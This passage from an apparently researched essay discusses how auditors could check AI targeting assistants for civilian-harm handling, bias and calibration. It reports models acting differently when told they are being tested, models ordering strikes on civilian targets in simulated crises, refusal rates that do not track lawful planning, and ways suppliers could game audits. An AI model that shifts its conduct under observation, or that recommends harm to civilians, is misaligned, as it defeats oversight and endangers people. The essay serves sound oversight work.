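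The second American text is the Department of Defense's Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for reducing and responding to civilian harm. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, approved it on 21 December 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023). The instruction doesn't prescribe how a targeting screen should word or arrange information about civilian harm.

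According to Just Security, senior officials asked Hegseth to rescind the instruction. He announced no decision, but the Pentagon has since ended funding for part of the programme (Stars and Stripes, 2026). A Department of Defense (2026) memorandum still listed the instruction among its references on 9 June, so it apparently remained in force then. In May, however, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department lacked many of the staff and tools needed to carry it out (DoD OIG, 2026). Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) suggests that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

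These cuts limit what a contract can achieve. A supplier can build a page that shows "People inside: unknown", but somebody in the armed forces has to find out the answer. Without staff to do that, a screen that met the contract would mostly show unknowns.

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that AI systems used in military decisions support human judgement rather than replace it, and it warns about automation bias and the pressure of speed. Its recommendations are not binding, and they do not specify how a screen should present an unverified count of civilians or an old label.

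Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, is more relevant. It applies the ministry's principle that the relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in the means to do so. A buyer could cite this principle as grounds for all ten rules. But the directive doesn't define what an officer must understand about the people near a target, so a supplier could comply by explaining how the score works.

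The details matter now because Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web, which RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes as a structure to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. Longo argues that early choices about what a screen shows can shape procedures and training for years. Overton's *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026) criticises the country's secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors, while Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness. The ministry could publish its display rules without revealing any target, so that outsiders could judge whether the rules were good enough.

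Britain would find one of the rules especially hard to follow. Overton (2026) criticises the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody can work out how often past harm estimates were right, so officers can't know how far to trust the next one.

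## How could anyone check that the system behaves as required?

Auditors can check a targeting assistant in four ways: test the software alone, watch officers use it in a simulation, study the logs of its real use, and compare harm estimates with what happened. A supplier or an army that wants a good result can game all four.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options, and it committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". To justify confidence in systems like this, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) asks for a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For the display rules in the previous section, the claim might be that a page always shows "unknown" when nobody has counted the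 people in a building, and the evidence might be a test on 500 buildings. The argument would be that the software in the field behaves like the software in the test. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest of the three for AI agents, because an agent that remembers earlier work may behave differently a month later even if nobody has updated it. They suggest setting conditions under which test results expire.

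### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired-case test, an auditor gives the software two files that differ in one fact and compares the results. For example, the person sleeping in the house beside the warehouse might be a 15-year-old boy in one file and a 30-year-old man in the other. If neither is a fighter, the law protects them equally. The software fails if it puts the boy in the first line and the man in the last, or if it writes that the strike would "kill" the boy but "affect" the man. Auditors can vary nationality or religion in the same way.

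Language models word their answers differently each time, so the auditor has to run each version repeatedly. If "kill" appears on 28 of 30 pages about the boy and 19 of 30 about the man, chance alone would produce such a gap in about one test in a hundred.

The two files must also match in everything else, which is easy to get wrong. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes test prompts about military recruits that were meant to vary only in age, race and gender. One version said "this young woman, while young, has great potential", and the other said "this young person, has great potential". Recruits aged 60 were "elderly", "old" or "young" depending on their race and gender. A model that treated two of these recruits differently might have been responding to the wording. Using a fixed text with one blank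 to fill in avoids this problem.

Some differences between the two pages are legitimate. For example, a page may mention that a small child can't respond to a warning. In a medical study, *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged whether the answers to each pair of questions should differ, and decided that for 91% of the pairs they should not. They found bias in about 26% of cases, but some graders saw it significantly more often than others. Auditors of a targeting assistant should therefore write down the permitted differences before they run the test. Otherwise the supplier can defend any difference afterwards as relevant.

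A supplier can also pass a test by choosing easy cases. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how 11 language models ranked the urgency of emergency calls when the suspect's religious appearance, gender or race changed. Six of the 15 pairs of calls showed almost no bias. All six described violence in progress, and every model gave them the same high priority. The other nine produced all the measured bias. A targeting test made up of clear cases such as rocket launchers in open fields would probably reveal no problems either, so auditors need plenty of doubtful cases.

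### What the military benchmarks measure

Researchers have begun to test language models on the law of war, and the results depend heavily on what the models have to do. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military rules. In one, destroying a target would probably kill 15 civilians, and the model has to identify the rule of proportionality as the limit on the attack. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the best.

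A model that knows a rule may still break it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 play out 90 simulated crises, each with six fictional countries and 14 turns. GPT-4o ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about a third of its crises, Gemini in 16.7% and LLaMA in 66.7%. These rates sound worse than they are, because each crisis involved up to 252 choices and the menu openly offered a refugee camp and a hospital as targets. The models were also playing national leaders, not advising an officer, and all three are now old. But the simulations showed how behavior changed during a crisis, which a quiz can't do. The average expected death toll from strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

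Drinkall's crises were identical except for the region, so they also work as a paired-case test. Region made no significant difference to strikes on purely civilian targets. But Gemini 2.5 chose about 1.8 times as many strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. As with the emergency calls, the difference appeared where the right answer was less obvious.

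In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for plans in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The share of legal constraints that the plans respected ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31% for a small Llama model that can run on a laptop. When the researchers compressed the small model to make it lighter and faster, its score fell to 7.5%. An army that plans to field a compressed model therefore needs to test that version rather than the full one.

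A model's refusal rate was a poor sign of how lawful its plans were. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8%, yet Claude's plans complied more often. The commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. One weakness of the study is that the three language models that did the grading, using checklists from military lawyers, were also among the nine tested.

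These benchmarks measure what a model would choose or recommend. A targeting assistant could score well on all of them and still show a zero for a building that nobody has checked, so auditors would have to write separate tests for the display rules.

Testers would also have to hide that they were testing. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be, as a national leader, to start a war. Half of the 12,800 requests began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding that sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. One Gemini model's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06.

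The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the most influence on 12. The weight of civilian casualties barely changed on average, but the other facts counted for less, which an auditor might mistake for greater concern about civilians. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive. Whatever the reason, an assistant could put information about civilians at the top of the page in an announced test and lower down in ordinary use. Auditors should submit files that look like a normal day's work to the exact version used in the field, and keep the test cases secret so that suppliers can't train on them.

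### Planting errors for officers to find

Even a page that meets every rule may not help the person reading it. To test whether it does, auditors can put officers in a simulation, plant errors in some of the target files, and see who notices. One file might have a ten-year-old label for a building that is now a clinic. In another, two people might walk into the yard after the harm estimate was made.

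The auditors should count how often officers refuse sound targets as well as faulty ones, as in the exercise suggested earlier for testing displays. In this invented example, officers review 100 targets, 20 of them faulty, using an old display and two possible replacements.

| Display | Faulty targets refused | Sound targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| New A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
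| New B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |

Display A helped officers tell the two kinds of target apart, while Display B made them 30 percentage points more likely to refuse either kind. Officers should also state why they refused, since an officer who rejects the clinic because the weather looks bad hasn't found the fault.

A second useful measure is how long officers spend on each case. Officers who spend as long on a simple case as on a doubtful one are probably not responding to the evidence. A third is situational awareness, for which Devitt recommends established tests. Its three levels are perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what comes next. In one common method, the researcher freezes the simulation, hides the screens and asks questions. An officer might remember that seven people live next door without having realised that the bomb would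 reach them. Devitt suggests that a morally disengaged operator could get stuck at the first level.

Devitt adapts the critical decision method, an interview that takes someone back through a decision step by step, to find out whether officers feel responsible and to what extent. She adds three sets of questions. The first is about responsibility and includes the request to "describe precisely when you no longer felt responsible". The second, about agency, asks when officers did and didn't feel free to apply their own considerations. The third asks when they felt they had the skills, knowledge and abilities to make the decision. Each set also asks which features of the process affected the feeling.

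Officers' answers to these questions can reveal problems that a single rating would miss. If most officers say they stopped feeling responsible when the score appeared, designers could try showing the evidence first. If they felt responsible but not capable, they may need training or more time. Devitt proposes the questions without testing them, and officers can easily fake their answers, because they know the army wants them to say they felt fully responsible. Auditors should compare each officer's answers with what that officer did about the planted faults.

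Devitt also adapts a scorecard that researchers developed with the workplace-safety regulator in the Australian state of New South Wales. The scorecard sorts the risks of AI at work into three groups (the human condition, worker safety and oversight) and covers each stage from the first idea through development to use. The employer rates each risk. In one of the military examples Devitt adds, an army takes a tool designed to spot passing civilians and uses it to target everyone who moves in an area. In another, staff receive orders drafted by a language model and have no way to check them before passing them on.

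The scorecard is useful because it makes an army look for hazards it might not have considered, such as safety checks that lapse after six months without an incident, but it can't show that a screen works. Because the army rates itself, an outside auditor could ask for proof behind each rating, such as the date when somebody last checked the software's recommendations by hand. There may also be a legal reason to do this early. Devitt quotes a 2013 ruling in which Britain's Supreme Court found it easier to fault the military for decisions about training or equipment before deployment than for decisions in the field. The case concerned the safety of the army's own soldiers, not civilians.

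An army can make any simulation easier than the real job. It can send its best crew, allow ten minutes per target, or let the officers find out about the clinic beforehand. If a fifth of the targets are faulty, officers will be more suspicious than they would be at work, where faults may be rarer. The auditor should choose the officers at random, use the real quota and keep the share of faults low, which means running many more cases.

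### What a 98% approval rate means

Logs record real decisions rather than rehearsed ones. A good log includes the page as the officer saw it, how long it stayed open, which records the officer opened, what the assistant recommended and what the officer decided.

The approval rate, the most obvious number to take from a log, can be the same for very different reasons. Suppose officers approved 980 of 1,000 nominations. Only 20 may have been faulty, and the officers refused them all. Or 100 may have been faulty, and the officers refused ten of those and ten sound ones, but approved the other 90 faulty ones. Or analysts may have removed most of the faulty nominations before the log began.

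Auditors can distinguish these possibilities by having a second team review a random sample of the approved targets without seeing the score or the first decision. In the second case, a careful team would reject about nine in 100. The team needs access to sources beyond the original file, or it will repeat any mistake in the database. It should also review some of the refused targets, since operators can be wrong to override the software.

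Approval times can reveal a problem more directly. The sample page about the warehouse takes roughly half a minute to read, so if half the approvals took less than 20 seconds, many officers can't have read it all. Longer times are weaker evidence that officers did read it, because a page can stay open while the officer talks to a colleague. Richard and colleagues make the general point that an operator's presence isn't enough to infer human oversight.

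These numbers lose their value once commanders judge officers by them. Officers can meet a required 5% refusal rate by refusing the least important nominations, and a 30-second minimum by simply waiting. Auditors should therefore avoid announcing targets for such measures. Someone other than the supplier should also keep a copy of the log.

With logs, blame also tends to fall on the operators. Devitt discusses the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The army punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including a general, but the charity that ran the hospital never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. A log for a targeting assistant should therefore also record who set the quota, the score threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, and when they changed them.

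### Ten harmful strikes or thirty

Auditors have to compare the harm estimates with outcomes to find out whether they were right, because none of the checks so far can show that. Suppose an assistant gave a 95% chance of no civilian harm for each of 200 strikes. If it is well calibrated, about 5% of the strikes, or 10, should have harmed civilians, though chance could easily make the number anything from 4 to 16. If investigators find 30, the real rate was 15%, three times what the assistant forecast, and the estimates are miscalibrated.

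The check needs many strikes. With only 20, the forecast implies one harmful strike, and chance alone would produce three or more about one time in 13. The check also works best when the errors are independent. If one outdated map caused 20 of the 30 harmful strikes, replacing the map may matter more than adjusting the forecasts.

A supplier could pass this check with useless software. Suppose that half of the 200 strikes carry no risk to civilians and the other half each carry a 10% risk. An assistant that gives every strike a 95% chance of causing no civilian harm would be perfectly calibrated, since about ten strikes would cause harm, but it wouldn't help officers tell the risky strikes from the safe ones. Auditors should also check that harm is more common among strikes where the assistant forecast a higher risk.

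Undercounting civilian harm is a bigger problem. If 30 strikes harmed civilians but the army finds out about only ten, a forecast of ten looks perfect. An army that rarely investigates will therefore have an assistant that seems more accurate than it is, and officers will trust it more.

Official and independent counts of civilian casualties can differ widely. For 2025, the Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three strikes on Yemen that April, according to the Associated Press (2026). Independent groups counted more deaths in the same campaign, which lasted from 15 March to 6 May. A joint report by the Yemeni group Mwatana and Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counted 208 killed and 341 injured. Airwars recorded at least 224 deaths, as Middle East Eye (2025) reported, and the Yemen Data Project at least 238, including 24 children. These death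 tolls are 36% to 56% higher than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's figure also excludes anyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

A calibration check depends on the number of harmful strikes more than on the number of deaths. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 American strikes. If only three of them harmed civilians, the rate was 0.9%, and an assistant that had forecast a 99% chance of no harm each time would look excellent. But suppose that the 85 additional deaths in the project's count came from other strikes that killed five people each. That would make 20 harmful strikes, a rate of about 6%, and the same forecasts would have been badly wrong. (The five is invented, and some of the additional deaths may belong to the three strikes the Pentagon counted.)

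The standard of proof can also hide harm. Central Command concluded that the three strikes "more likely than not" harmed civilians. If that is the threshold for counting a strike, ten strikes that each had a 40% chance of harming civilians would add nothing to the official count, although about four of them probably harmed them.

Independent counts can also be wrong, because investigators can't reach every site and may not know whether a dead man was a fighter. *Deaths and Human Costs* (2026) is harder to dismiss because Mwatana's field team visited several of the strike locations, but the team was working in a country at war. Auditors can compare the forecasts with both the lowest and the highest count without first settling which is right. If the forecasts fail even with the army's own count, they are too optimistic whichever count is right.

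### Who could look inside

Whoever does the comparison needs both the forecasts and a reliable record of the harm. The army has the forecasts but often has a poor record of the harm, while outside groups may have a better record but can't see the forecasts.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, are the obvious choice because they can examine secret files and question staff. The Pentagon's inspector general has already examined the department's work on civilian protection. But *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Trump administration has fired inspectors general. Inspectors who can lose their jobs for an unwelcome finding are a weak check on the people who can fire them.

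Legislatures can demand documents, question officials in closed sessions and withhold money. In practice they see what the military sends them, often late. The assessment of the three Yemen strikes became public in August 2026, 16 months after the strikes, and the Pentagon had not yet submitted the full annual report it belonged to. Senators are still waiting for the Minab inquiry. To check an assistant, a legislature would need the forecast for each strike rather than a yearly total of deaths. It could require those forecasts by law.

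Allies could make their help conditional on access to test results and logs, since they hold security clearances and may share the legal risk. Britain reportedly refuelled American aircraft during the Yemen campaign and carried out its own strike, so it had good reason to ask how reliable the American harm estimates were. No such review of a targeting assistant seems to be public. Britain would also be an awkward examiner, given Overton's criticism that its defence ministry fails to record civilian harm, and allies who depend on American intelligence may not want to insist on access.

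Casualty recorders can work without anyone's permission. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group spent months going through public information about the Minab school and identified 157 of the dead by name. But Airwars can't see what the commander's screen showed or how long anybody looked at it, and it usually can't tell whether an assistant was involved.

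An army could have its forecasts checked against these groups' records without showing the groups any secrets. Before each strike, its software would send a sealed copy of the forecast to a body outside the chain of command, so that nobody could change it afterwards. Reviewers with security clearances would later match the forecasts to the army's and the groups' lists of harmful strikes. They could then publish a result such as "200 strikes at 95%, of which between 12 and 30 harmed civilians" without giving an enemy information about any particular target.
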